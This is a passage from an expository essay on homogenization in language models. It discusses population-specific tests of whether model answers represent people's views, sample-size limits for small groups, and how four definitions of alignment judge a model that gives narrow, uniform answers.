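A test of representation therefore has to specify a population, whose members then say whether an answer expresses their view, as participants did in the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. Researchers can then report the results separately for each group. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that homogenization should be a central concern of AI safety, and similarly holds that diversity has meaning only in a stated context, where the people affected have specified which differences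 matter.

Such tests need large samples, because a small set of answers will usually miss a rare view even if the model is perfectly representative. Small groups are also hard to survey. A group that makes up 2% of a sample of 1,208 has about 24 members, so the margin of error on an evenly divided question is roughly 20 percentage points.

Researchers can examine which human answers a model misses even when nobody has labelled the views in advance. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* found that models fell furthest behind a human sample on unusual responses, those far from the centre of the human range. In Harry Potter fan fiction, the passages a model missed were more likely to contain characters from outside the series and fragmentary prose. An unusual passage isn't necessarily a minority group's view, but this analysis can identify what is missing, which a single diversity score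 can't.

### What each definition of alignment implies

If alignment means giving the answers people approve of most on average, homogenization is not a failure. The model that nearly always recommends exemptions is doing what its developers trained it to do, and a more varied model would score lower on average approval.

If alignment means serving the person who asks, a narrow default is a failure only when it stops people from getting the answers they want. Users with different values should therefore be able to steer the model equally well, but the uneven results across countries and political groups suggest that they often can't.

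If alignment means treating people fairly when they disagree, a model can give nearly the same answer every time, as long as that answer sets out the reasonable positions. Lake and colleagues' results suggest that tuning can help models give such answers. But the models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested scored low, which means they still left many people feeling unrepresented.

If alignment means reproducing a population's views, homogenization is a failure whenever that population disagrees, and so is producing answers with more variety than the population's views.
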